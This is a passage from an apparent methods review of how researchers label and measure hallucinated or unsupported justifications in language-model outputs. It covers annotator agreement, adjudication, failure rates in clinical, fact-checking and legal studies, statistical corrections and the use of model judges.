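Annotators could have several of these disputes over the bridge passage. "The bridge is closed to lorries" changes the time frame, because the passage reports a closure in 1987 but not whether it ended. "Lorries used the bridge for 55 years" requires a subtraction and the assumption that lorries could cross from the day it opened. A strict annotator would reject both sentences, while a more lenient one might accept them without noticing that they add anything.

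The three-way scheme makes disputes over partial support irrelevant, but disputes over world knowledge still affect whether a claim counts as supported at all. Jacovi and colleagues suggest clearer guidance on when to use world knowledge, clearer boundaries between the attribution labels, and annotators who know the subject.

Lehtinen and colleagues had a similar problem with a single definition. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer multiple-choice questions about short programs, such as which line ends a loop, and explain each answer. Two researchers then read the 169 wrong answers and drew up ten codes for the "decisive error", the first thing that makes the explanation wrong. The codes included miscounting lines, describing program steps that do not happen, and hallucinating to justify a wrong answer already given.

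Some answers could fit more than one code. In one program, a loop ends on line 7, but GPT-4 answered line 6. Its explanation correctly placed line 7 inside the loop and then repeated that the loop ended on line 6. The researchers coded this as hallucinating to justify the answer, although another reader might have coded it as a miscounted line.

Both researchers coded the same 54 answers, with a kappa of 0.501. Half of their disagreements came from different interpretations of one code. They discussed the conflicts, agreed on an interpretation and coded the remaining 115 answers. The moderate kappa therefore overstates how unclear the codebook was as a whole, since clarifying one definition might have removed half of the disagreements. But Lehtinen and colleagues report no kappa for those 115 answers, so readers cannot tell how much the discussion helped.

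### Practice, training and cost

A practice round like this is worth the effort when it exposes a faulty definition before most of the work begins. But training does not guarantee high agreement. Jacovi and colleagues ran three pilot rounds to choose and train annotators, revising the task along the way and discarding the pilot labels, and alpha still stayed below 0.5. The *HalluVerse25* annotators had one 45-minute session and reached a kappa of at least 0.72 in every language. Their task was much easier because they could compare the edited sentence with the original word by word.

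The cost of adding annotators also varies widely between tasks. For the study of controversial topics, the researchers paid an annotation provider $49 an hour for 25 hours. With 274 responses and five annotators for each, that comes to about 66 seconds and 89 cents per judgement. At the same hourly rate, REVEAL's 300 to 600 seconds per step would cost about $4 to $8 for one annotator, or $20 to $41 for five. A project with a fixed budget may have to choose between labelling more justifications and getting more opinions on each.

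### Experts and lay readers

Experts may notice faults that other annotators miss. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) tested this with explanations of automated predictions about credit and diabetes risk. Nine experts in artificial intelligence and 11 lay readers compared 20 explanations written by an OpenAI model with versions built from fixed templates. They rated factual correctness from 1 to 5 and were told to count any information that was not in the given context as incorrect, even if it seemed plausible.

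| Group | Template | Language model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.54 | 3.82 | below 0.01 |
| Lay readers | 3.59 | 3.79 | 0.42 |

The experts rated the model's explanations as clearly less correct than the templates. Lay readers rated them slightly more correct on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups found the model's explanations more coherent, plausible and useful.

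The experts' scores were lowest, at 2.35, for explanations of how much each input had contributed to a prediction. The model sometimes misread the direction of the bars in a chart, even though the prompt explained it. Someone who works with such charts is more likely to catch that mistake than a lay reader, who may mainly notice that the explanation reads well.

Agreement within each group was very low. Alpha for factual correctness was 0.018 among experts and 0.036 among lay readers, even though Feustel and colleagues calculated it from the three people in each group who agreed most. The significance test treated the ratings as independent, although many came from the same people. The experts' average rating gives reason to suspect that the model's explanations had more errors, but the individual ratings are too inconsistent to identify which explanations were wrong.

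A drawback of using experts, besides the expense, is that they can fill gaps in a justification from what they already know. The HalluTruthQA project used its experts more selectively. One expert in each of four fields checked the questions and reference answers, then two research assistants independently reviewed the data and sent unclear or disputed cases back to the expert. For justifications, an expert could similarly write down what the evidence establishes and which background facts are allowed, and other people could do most of the labelling.

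### Adjudication

Adjudication usually gives every item a single label, but agreement measured afterwards is no longer between independent judgments. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues, 2026), for example, language models turned car-search filters, such as a minimum price, into ordinary sentences. One of the researchers and a committee of three model judges then checked whether 100 of these sentences kept to the filters.

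The researcher labelled the cases without seeing the committee's labels and agreed with the committee on 72 of them. The researcher then rechecked the 16 cases in which all three models gave the opposite label, and changed 11 labels after finding slips such as a missed filter or an unnoticed reversal. Agreement rose to 83%.

With only two labels, every change in those 16 cases turned a disagreement into an agreement, so the agreement figure could only go up. Nobody rechecked the 72 cases where the researcher and the committee had agreed, so any mistakes they shared stayed in the data. The corrected labels are probably better than the originals, but the 72% figure is the one based on independent judgement. It compares one person with a group of models, so it does not measure agreement between people. Ventirozos and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

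A fairer check would mix the disputed cases with a random sample of agreed ones, without telling the reviewer which are which. This takes more work, because most of the agreed cases will need no change, but it can reveal errors that both sides made.

Adjudication can also make a dataset largely one person's judgement. In another part of the same project, annotators wrote car-search queries and translated them into filters, and a second round covered the same items. The two rounds disagreed on 132 of 176 items. The lead researcher chose one of the versions for 112 of these and discarded the other 20. The lead researcher therefore settled 72% of the 156 remaining items.

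*VeriTrail* replaced the annotators' labels with a researcher's label when there was no majority, or when the research team decided that the annotators had misapplied the instructions or missed evidence. This can correct mistakes, but it lets the team's reading of the instructions override a majority. *FaithBench* instead encouraged annotators to keep their labels in the discussion round if they were confident, which preserves honest disagreement but leaves some items without an agreed label.

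### Dropping or keeping disputed items

Some projects remove the items that annotators cannot settle. Jacovi and colleagues set aside every reasoning chain with at least one low-agreement step. Only about 6% of all steps were low-agreement, but they appeared in 18% of the chains. The remaining chains make a cleaner test for automatic checkers, since a checker doesn't lose points for disagreeing with an almost arbitrary label, but the scores describe the easier cases. The researchers published the disputed chains as a separate set, with all five annotations for each label, so others can study them.

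Whether to drop an item depends partly on why annotators disagree about it. One view is that each item has a right label, so when annotators disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake. The 11 corrected slips in the car-search study support this view, as do the frequent individual errors among the TRIVIA+ annotators. If this view is right, more training and more votes should bring the labels closer to the truth.

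The opposing view is that some items have no single right label under the rules given. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) calls ambiguous annotation a major limitation of existing benchmarks. It notes that the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues depends on what a "generic hearer" would accept. Annotators may imagine that hearer differently. *FaithBench* includes a "questionable" label for cases where the classification may depend on whom you ask.

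SHROOM's five annotators were unanimous on 183 of 499 outputs, split four to one on 171 and three to two on 145. If 60% of all possible annotators would call an output hallucinated, a new panel of five would reach the opposite majority about 32% of the time. At 80%, the chance falls to about 6%. A majority label does not show how divided the annotators were, which is a good reason to publish the votes with it.

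It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether annotators disagree because of error or ambiguity. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* describes an automatic method that flags items where human labels differ from those of several model judges, but notes that this method cannot separate the two causes either. Asking annotators how sure they are helps find difficult items. In *VeriTrail*, alpha dropped to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator had reported uncertainty. The researchers suggest that future datasets include the distribution of annotators' judgements alongside single labels.

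Each view is right about some items, and a reviewer can often tell which applies by asking each annotator to point to the relevant words in the evidence. If one annotator missed that a justification says 1978 where the passage says 1987, the label is a mistake and the project should correct it. If they disagree over "The bridge is closed to lorries", both have read the passage correctly, but the codebook lacks a rule about tense. Adding the rule and relabelling similar cases would resolve the disagreement.

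Some disagreements remain after both kinds of repair. REVEAL includes a step that names Jonathan Nolan as the director of "Westworld", with evidence that he directed the pilot of the television series. Whether the evidence supports the step depends on which "Westworld" the step refers to and whether directing one episode is enough. A project can adopt a strict rule and label the step unsupported, but later users could still learn from the split vote that careful readers understood the sentence differently.

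## How often models' justifications fail

Published failure rates for recent models range from less than 1% to about two thirds of claims. Much of that variation arises because researchers counted different things as failures, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the task, the evidence and the label definition.

Current models still add to or distort the documents they are given. On a leaderboard for grounded summaries run by the software company Vectara, the latest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on October 22, 2026, according to *GauntletScore* (2026). These figures measure support but not sufficiency, because a summary has no answer to establish. Studies of justifications themselves are less common, and most cover medicine, fact-checking or law.

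### Clinical reasoning

The most detailed recent figures are in a study from October 2026. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, had four models state their reasons on three tasks, with 200 items each:

- Exam questions about a clinical case, with no source document. The researchers checked the reasons against the case, the answer options and a human-written explanation of the right answer, and then against a collection of medical texts.
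- Questions about a patient's discharge notes, which the models could read.
- Error detection, in which a model compared a discharge summary with a record of the hospital stay, marked unsupported statements and said why they were unsupported.

A model judge, Gemma 4 31B, split each justification into claims and labelled them. The table gives the average share of claims with each fault when a model worked alone. The first two columns come from the exam questions, and the last two combine the other tasks.

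| Model | Contradicted by a medical reference | Not verifiable from any reference | Contradicts the patient's record | Contradicts another claim in the same justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.2% | 11.0% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 5.6% | 14.7% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.0% | 15.8% | 19.0% | 2.4% |

The third column is the closest to a hallucination rate for justifications, but it understates that rate because it leaves out claims that the record doesn't mention. In the bridge example, it would count the wrong year, 1978, but not the 1986 ministry inspection. The undercount could be large, since other studies have found more baseless claims than contradictions.

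The rates in the second column, by contrast, are probably too high, because a true claim counts as unverifiable if the references don't cover it. Jang and colleagues call the rate an upper bound. In a pilot on 336 claims that the explanations left open, they settled 68% using their own collection of texts and 42% using the passages supplied with the benchmark, so a smaller collection would have made the same models look worse.

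More accurate models did not always give better justifications. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash answered more exam questions correctly than GPT-5.4-mini, but 20.3% of its claims were contradicted or unverifiable, compared with 15.3% of GPT-5.4-mini's. Having several copies of a model confer did not reliably reduce hallucinations. In 36 comparisons with a single model, the hallucination rate clearly fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight. When three DeepSeek specialists reported to a moderator, contradicted claims fell from 5.6% to 4.9%, but unverifiable ones rose from 14.7% to 17.4%.

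GPT-5.4-mini improved more when the researchers showed it the claims that the judge had flagged and asked it to answer again. Its share of contradicted claims fell from 4.2% to 2.0%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the smallest model, did not measurably improve.

The labels behind these rates are fairly noisy. Two of the researchers labelled samples by hand and agreed on 64% of the factual labels, 64% of those for conflict with the record, and 72% of those for self-contradiction, with kappas of 0.41 to 0.44. The large gap between the smallest model and the others is probably real, but a difference of one or two points may not be.

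### Quotations and sources for medical claims

In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Depending on the model, the quotations did not fully support 21.0% to 66.2% of the claims. Quotations that gave no support or contradicted the claim were rare for every model. A model judge assigned these labels, and two people who independently labelled 70 cases agreed closely with it and with each other (kappa 0.81 to 0.86).

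A quotation can fall short by covering only part of the claim, which the researchers call an unsupported addition. As with the "partial support" label, the rest of the source may still support the remainder of the claim. The 21% to 66% range therefore shows how often quotations are inadequate, and the rate of hallucination could be much lower.

When a model finds its own sources, its justifications can also fail because of a poor search. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduces SourceCheckup, an automated procedure that asks a model medical questions, splits each response into statements and downloads the web pages it cites. Even a medically correct statement may lack support because the model picked the wrong page.

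Earlier medical studies had doctors read the models' reasoning. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, two physicians checked 100 of GPT-4's diagnostic rationales for false logic and inaccuracies, to compare the rationales behind right and wrong answers. The physicians did not see the question, the correct answer or the grade. Hiding the grade is good practice, because a reader who knows that a diagnosis is wrong will look harder for a mistake. But a physician who hasn't read the case cannot tell whether the model invented a symptom, so this design can miss hallucinations. Accuracy alone can't reveal them either, a point that *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes about a model that reads images.

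### Explanations of fact-checks

The largest hand-labelled collection of fact-checking explanations is the Chinese one in *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Eleven models each judged 2,000 news claims and explained their verdicts. Annotators compared the 22,000 explanations with evidence from fact-checking sites and found flaws in 4,891 (22%). Two people labelled each explanation and a third settled disagreements. Fleiss' kappa was 0.76.

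The models worked from memory without seeing that evidence, so many of the flaws are factual errors rather than misreadings of a source. The table groups the seven types of flaw into four.

| Flaw | With a right verdict | With a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Invents facts | 132 (31%) | 1,571 (35%) |
| Gets real facts wrong | 71 (17%) | 1,269 (28%) |
| Contradicts itself or the user's text, or ignores the instructions | 140 (33%) | 541 (12%) |
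| Overgeneralises or says too little | 85 (20%) | 1,082 (24%) |
| Total | 428 | 4,463 |

The last type of flaw is the closest to an insufficient justification. In one example, the only support for the claim that a new battery lasts ten times as long is that technology is progressing rapidly.

Only 9% of the flawed explanations came with a correct verdict. Average accuracy in the study's main tests was about 70%. If accuracy was similar here, roughly 3% of correct verdicts and two thirds of wrong ones had a flawed explanation. The 3% figure may be too low, because annotators could see from the evidence which verdicts were wrong and had less reason to look for mistakes in the explanations for correct ones.

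*Explainable Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Bordea, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, is closer to the task of justifying a verdict from given evidence. Bordea gave four small models (Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Phi, with 3 to 8.5 billion parameters) claims with evidence, and the models had to justify a label from that evidence alone. The sample had 350 numerical claims from the QuanTemp dataset and 150 claims from HoVer, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia sentences.

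Bordea describes the hallucinations but doesn't give a percentage. Gemma sometimes cited sources that were not in the evidence, Llama 2 added context, and Mistral's mistakes were mostly omissions. Hallucinations were much more common when the models had to choose the label themselves than when the prompt supplied it. But the models also tried to justify a supplied label when it was the opposite of the right one, so supplying the label still carries risk.

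The models easily missed small additions to a claim. HoVer includes a claim that a ship ran aground in 1972. After Bordea added that this happened in summer, the models still called the claim supported, although the season was not in the evidence.

The thesis also includes faithfulness scores, but these are hard to interpret because the same four models assigned them and the manual check was limited. Gemma got the highest score on QuanTemp when the label was given, which Bordea attributes to its long answers that repeat much of the evidence. On HoVer, the models seem to have given wordy answers lower scores.

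The AVeriTeC contests score systems on whether they reach the right verdict with good enough evidence, not on human judgements of their justifications. The best of 21 entries in the 2024 contest scored 63% on this measure, according to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024). *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* describes the same scoring principle for the following year.

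Teams in a related contest on claims with images did submit justifications. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, report that a model judge compared them with human-written references on 352 claims. Justification scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.56. The top two teams scored almost the same on the main measure (0.546 and 0.537) but differed more on justifications (0.556 and 0.433).

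A sound justification can differ from the reference, so a score of 0.556 does not mean that 44% of the justifications failed. People in this contest rated only the evidence the systems retrieved. Their ratings of how fully that evidence covered the reference evidence correlated at 0.50 with each other and 0.31 with the automatic scores. The justification scores come from the same family of methods, so they deserve similar caution.

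A more direct test is to withhold the relevant evidence, as Pavlíček and colleagues did in the experiment described earlier. Their systems still returned a decided verdict on 7% to 14% of the 300 claims. Such a verdict can rarely have a correct justification, because one of the remaining passages would have to bear on the claim.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers need to know both whether an answer states the law correctly and whether the cited case supports it. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) checks the two separately in three commercial tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. It labels each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and also gives each correct answer one of three labels for its sources. The examples below answer the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

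| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The key statements cite relevant legal sources. | "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right |
| Misgrounded | The cited source does not support the statement. | "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona* |
| Ungrounded | The key statements have no citation. | "Yes", with no case |

An answer is "accurate" if it is correct and grounded, "incomplete" if it is a refusal or ungrounded, and "hallucinated" if it is incorrect or misgrounded. A misgrounded answer corresponds to a right answer with a hallucinated justification. The incorrect category is broader because it includes any false statement of law, whatever reasons the tool gives.

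The researchers registered 202 questions in advance, typed them into each product between March and May 2024, and graded the answers by hand. A fourth person, working only from the written criteria, regraded 48 of the answers and gave 85.4% of them the same final label (kappa 0.77). The last column of the next table leaves out incomplete answers and is calculated from the rounded figures in the other columns.

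| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | about 33% | about 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% | about half |

Many of the errors were hard to spot because the cited case was real. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in a virtual world, but the court was only describing what the defendant had announced. To see the problem, a reader would have had to read the decision, not just check that the case existed.

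These rates can include justifications that are faithful to the evidence. If a tool retrieves a case that no longer applies and reports it accurately, the answer is misgrounded in the legal sense, even though the justification is faithful to the document the model was given. The researchers chose this definition because a lawyer relies on the whole product, including its search.

The vendors used narrower definitions. LexisNexis promised citations free of hallucinations, which is true only in the sense that its links lead to real documents. After the test, it said that its promise was "not perfection" and released a second version, which the results don't cover. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research but granted it after the first results came out.

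False citations have continued to reach the courts. *GauntletScore* refers to a public database that listed 2,292 cases with invented or suspect AI content by November 2026, from more than 40 countries. In one of them, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 for citing a case that does not exist. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of filings that involved AI, and the count omits false citations that nobody noticed.

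### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table below lists some of these results alongside one from *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit Answers, which writes answers from Reddit comments.

| Study | Models or tools | Evidence | Unit and sample | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Four models, 2026 | Patient records, supplied | Claims in justifications for 400 items per model | Contradicts the record | 5% to 19% |
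| Jang and colleagues | Same | None beyond the exam case | Claims in justifications for 200 items per model | Contradicted or not verifiable | 15% to 30% |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Several models, 2026 | Quotations chosen by the model | Clinical claims | Quotation does not fully support the claim | 21% to 66% |
| *The Wisdom of the Loudest* | Reddit Answers, 2026 | Reddit comments, retrieved | 2,000 claims | Unsupported by any of the comments | 11% or 29%, depending on the checker |
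| Guo and colleagues | Eleven models, 2025 | None | 22,000 whole explanations | Any of seven flaws | 22% |
| *Hallucination-Free?* | Three legal tools, 2024 | Legal documents, retrieved | Whole answers to 202 questions | False statement or unsupportive citation | 17% to 33% |

The last column's rates for legal tools and for GPT-5.4-mini on patient records can't be compared directly, because the legal rate is for whole answers and the clinical one is for claims. If 7.3% of claims contradict the record and errors are independent, about 53% of justifications with ten claims will contain at least one contradiction. Length also affects comparisons within a single study. Westlaw's answers had about twice the hallucination rate of Lexis+ AI's, but they were also 60% longer and so had more statements that could be wrong.

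Even two per-claim rates can have different denominators. Jang and colleagues calculate the share of faulty claims in each justification and then average the shares. Suppose one justification has two claims, one of them faulty, and another has 18 claims, all sound. The average share is 25%, but only 1 of the 20 claims, or 5%, is faulty.

Samples differ just as much. Researchers who want to test hallucination detectors need plenty of hallucinations, so they look for hard questions. One of the two datasets in *Halluscoring 2026* was filtered for questions that consistently make models hallucinate, and the 35% rate of unfaithful answers in TRIVIA+ also comes from a sample chosen for errors. Other samples are balanced for convenience. Pavlíček and colleagues used equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, although about three in five claims in the full dataset are refuted. They warn that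 their accuracy figures do not apply to the full dataset. The 84 scientific claims that Ghafoor and colleagues studied are all false, so the results cannot show how well models justify true claims.

When evidence is retrieved rather than supplied, a failure may come from the search instead of the model's use of the evidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) placed a page containing the answer at the top of a model's search results and found that the model often did not open it. Putting the decisive passage in the prompt raised accuracy by 51 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron, compared with an uninformative passage. In *RW-Post*, a benchmark of social media posts with images, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested models without evidence, with fixed evidence and with open web search. Fixed evidence improved the verdicts and the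 faithfulness of the explanations.

Failure rates on different tasks may not be comparable even when the model is given the evidence. In one of the multi-agent systems that Jang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini contradicted the patient's record in 2.1% of its claims when answering questions about discharge notes and in 12.3% when explaining errors in a summary. Both tasks used the same model, judge and label.

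The ranking of two systems can reverse depending on whether refusals are included. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI left most questions without a complete answer, and about half of its complete answers were hallucinated. Pavlíček and colleagues found a similar effect with two sizes of the same model. The smaller model was right on 186 of 300 claims and the larger on 156, because the larger declined to decide far more often. When they did decide, the smaller model was right 75% of the time and the larger 81%.

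Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. When Pagadala and colleagues supplied passages that were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer, Gemma declined in 57.8% of its responses and Nemotron in 0.6%. A failure rate based only on the answers given can make a model look reliable because it declined every hard question, and a rate based on all questions can make a model look safe because it rarely answered. Readers therefore need both rates and the number of refusals. Crashes and unfinished responses should also be counted, as Pagadala and colleagues do for most of their measures.

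For the same reasons, comparing old studies with new ones does not measure progress. Nearly half of the explanations that Ye and Durrett collected for synthetic puzzles in 2022 were nonfactual, and 77% of REVEAL's chains had a step without full support, but neither task resembles the tasks of 2026. Measuring progress would require giving old and new models the same questions and evidence, and having annotators judge the justifications without knowing which model wrote them.

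### Sampling error

A failure rate from a sample is uncertain even if every label is right. Suppose annotators find that 15 of 100 randomly chosen justifications are hallucinated. If p is the observed rate, n is the sample size and z is 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If 15 of 100 justifications are faulty, the confidence interval for the true rate is about 9% to 23%. With 150 of 1,000, it narrows to about 13% to 17%. Zhang and Wu's 11 faulty justifications out of 100, reported earlier, are compatible with a true rate from 6% to 19%.

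Ejaz and colleagues found no wrong reasons in 50 sampled explanations where GPT-5.2, with reasoning on, had correctly accepted a definition. The true rate could still be as high as about 7%, the upper end of the confidence interval for 0 of 50.

Comparing two models takes more data than people often expect. If one model fails on 15 of 100 justifications and another on 25 of a different 100, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about −1 to 21 points. Testing both models on the same questions usually gives a more precise comparison, because neither is tested on an easier set.

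The formula assumes independent observations. Claims from the same justification often are not independent, so 1,000 claims from 50 justifications may not be much more informative than the 50 justifications. Jang and colleagues avoid this problem by resampling whole items when they calculate intervals.

None of this corrects for a biased choice of material. A thousand hard questions give a precise estimate of the failure rate only on hard questions.

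### Correcting for coding errors

Annotators miss some hallucinations and flag some sound justifications, and these mistakes don't generally balance out. If 10% of 1,000 justifications are hallucinated, and annotators catch 80% of those but wrongly flag 10% of the rest, they will flag 80 hallucinated justifications and 90 sound ones, for a measured hallucination rate of 17% instead of 10%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
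|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not hallucinated | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The annotators report a failure rate of 17% when the true rate is 10%, and more than half of the justifications they flag are sound. False alarms outnumber missed failures because there are nine times as many sound justifications as failed ones.

If s is the share of hallucinations that annotators catch, f is the share of sound justifications that they wrongly flag, and r is the true rate, the observed rate p is:

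p = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives the correction:

r = (p − f) / (s − f)

In the example, r = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10. The formula works only if annotators flag hallucinated justifications more often than sound ones (s > f). If p is smaller than f, r is negative, which suggests that the estimate of f is too high for this sample or that the sample is too small.

Coding errors also widen the uncertainty. If the same annotators flag 15 of 100 justifications, the corrected estimate is about 7%, and applying the formula to both ends of the sampling interval gives a range from zero to about 19%. The corrected rate is sensitive to f. With an observed rate of 17% and s at 80%, it is 16% if f is 5%, but 3% if f is 15%.

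Estimating s and f requires a sample with labels considered more reliable than the annotators' own, such as those from a careful expert review. The sample must include justifications the annotators passed as well as those they flagged, because the errors they missed are among the ones they passed. It should also resemble the material in the main study, since annotators who catch 80% of planted errors in short passages may catch far fewer in long ones. If one model writes longer or more fluent justifications than another, s and f may need separate estimates for each model.

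In an audit of Reddit Answers, the measured rate of unsupported claims varied widely between two automatic checkers given the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck, a model for checking claims against documents, flagged 28.8% as unsupported, while a general model judge flagged 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. The researchers accept neither checker's figure as the true rate. They treat the overlap as a conservative signal, but both checkers can make the same mistake, so the true rate could be below 8.7%. Both found the highest rate in finance, at 37.5% and 13.5%, which suggests that comparisons between topics may be more reliable than the overall rate.

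Errors sometimes cancel out. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a model, reports that a human expert and a model judge disagreed on individual claims but that the disagreements largely evened out in the totals. The main check used 99 claims, of which the judge had labeled 33 supported, 33 refuted and 33 insufficient. A balanced sample can make cancellation more likely. If coders catch 80% of faulty items (s) and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones (f), misses and false alarms are equal when a third of the items are faulty, so the observed rate is exactly right. At a true rate of 10%, the same coders would report 17%, and at 60% they would report 52%.

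The correction also assumes that someone can determine the right label. In the clinical study, the two human annotators gave different labels to more than a third of the claims they checked against medical references or patient records. A project would get different values of s and f depending on which annotator's labels it took as the standard. It can calculate the corrected rate with each annotator's labels and report the two results as a range.

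## Language models as annotators

People need minutes to check a long justification claim by claim, so few projects can pay them to check thousands. In *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers and language models mark errors in short texts written from data, such as weather forecasts. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. At the model's price, a project can label all its data, provided the labels are good enough.

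### Setting up a model judge

The prompt for a model judge has to contain everything a human annotator gets from a codebook and a labelling sheet: the evidence, the question, the answer, the justification, the definitions of the three labels and the order in which to apply them. A useful output format is one row per claim, with a label and a quotation from the evidence, followed by a label for the whole justification. A program can then check that each quotation appears in the evidence.

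Judges built for other tasks often get less information. In the TREC 2024 study, Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4o one sentence from an answer and one passage that it cited. In the prompt, they suggested putting "according to the citation" before the sentence, much like the test of Rashkin and colleagues, and asked for one of three support levels with no explanation. They did not include the user's question, so GPT-4o could not have detected an insufficient justification.

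Detailed guidelines seem to help. When Kasner and colleagues removed them from the prompt, a score for the overlap between model and human annotations fell from 0.16 to 0.09 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.23 to 0.19 for DeepSeek-R1. Adding five worked examples improved Llama 3.3's score but lowered DeepSeek-R1's. The stated criterion also matters, as Valjakka and colleagues showed by switching it between faithfulness and factual correctness. Whatever the prompt, a judge that only highlights errors will miss omissions, such as a justification that leaves out the reason for the bridge's closure, because there are no words to highlight.

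To validate the judge, people should label a random sample of the same material without seeing the judge's output. The project can then compare the human labels with the judge's, separately for each label, since a judge may be good at finding invented claims but poor at finding omissions.

Unreadable replies also need to be counted. In one run in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its reasoning before its labels, and a length limit cut off 977 of its 3,888 replies. The analysis plan treated missing labels as "no error", so the results for two of the six prompts mostly reflected the cut-offs.

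### People and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with trained assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs TREC. The assessors made 10,907 judgements on 45 submissions covering 36 topics. Each judgement covered one sentence and the first passage it cited. On 22 topics the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and on the other 14 they saw its label first.

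| Condition | Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch (6,742 pairs) | People | 2,752 | 1,652 | 2,338 |
| From scratch (6,742 pairs) | GPT-4o | 3,110 | 2,421 | 1,211 |
| GPT-4o's label shown (4,165 pairs) | People | 1,812 | 1,076 | 1,277 |
| GPT-4o's label shown (4,165 pairs) | GPT-4o | 2,045 | 1,330 | 790 |

When people labelled the pairs from scratch, they agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of them. Based on the totals in the table, chance agreement would be about 34%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.33.

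People chose "no support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o did. Of the pairs that people labeled "no support", GPT-4o gave about 39% the same label, but called 44% partially supported and 17% fully supported. Some of these disagreements were GPT-4o's mistakes. It sometimes chose "partial support" when the passage was on the same topic as the sentence but supported nothing in it, and it could overlook information at the end of a sentence.

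The human assessors made mistakes in both directions. One answer described Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas as age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage contained exactly that, but the assessor chose "no support". In other cases assessors missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, or accepted a sentence that the passage did not support. Thakur and colleagues suspect that those assessors relied on what they already knew about the topic. The 56% therefore measures how often GPT-4o and the assessors agreed, and GPT-4o's accuracy could be higher or lower.

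### When people see the model's label first

When the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, agreement rose to 72%. This may partly reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The published totals show how often people chose the same label as GPT-4o in each condition:

| GPT-4o's label | People working from scratch agreed | People who saw the label agreed |
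|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

Agreement rose most for "partial support", the least clear-cut label. Anchoring should be strongest there, because an unsure assessor can easily accept the suggestion. But the suggestion could also have helped, for example by prompting an assessor to recheck a passage for something they had missed.

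The two conditions also used different topics, and the second set may have been easier. GPT-4o used "partial support" slightly less often there, but if people had agreed with each of its labels as often as they did when labeling from scratch, the new mix of labels would have raised overall agreement only from 56% to about 57%. Other differences between the topics could also have affected agreement, so the study cannot show how much of the rise is due to anchoring.

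Experiments on the effect of model suggestions have found large shifts in annotators' labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to tag quotes from community conversations with themes. Some saw tags suggested by a model and others did not. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels significantly towards the model's. Grading the model against the assisted labels raised its measured performance. *The LLM Effect* (2024), a study of topic labelling, found that expert annotators' agreement with a model, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 43.9% without its suggestions and 71.5% with them.

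Both tasks leave more room for interpretation than checking a sentence against a passage, so the effect may be smaller for support labels. Even so, a project should not validate a judge with labels from people who have seen its output. To measure the effect, it can show annotators the judge's label for a random half of the same items and include a few deliberately wrong labels.

### A third opinion on the disputed pairs

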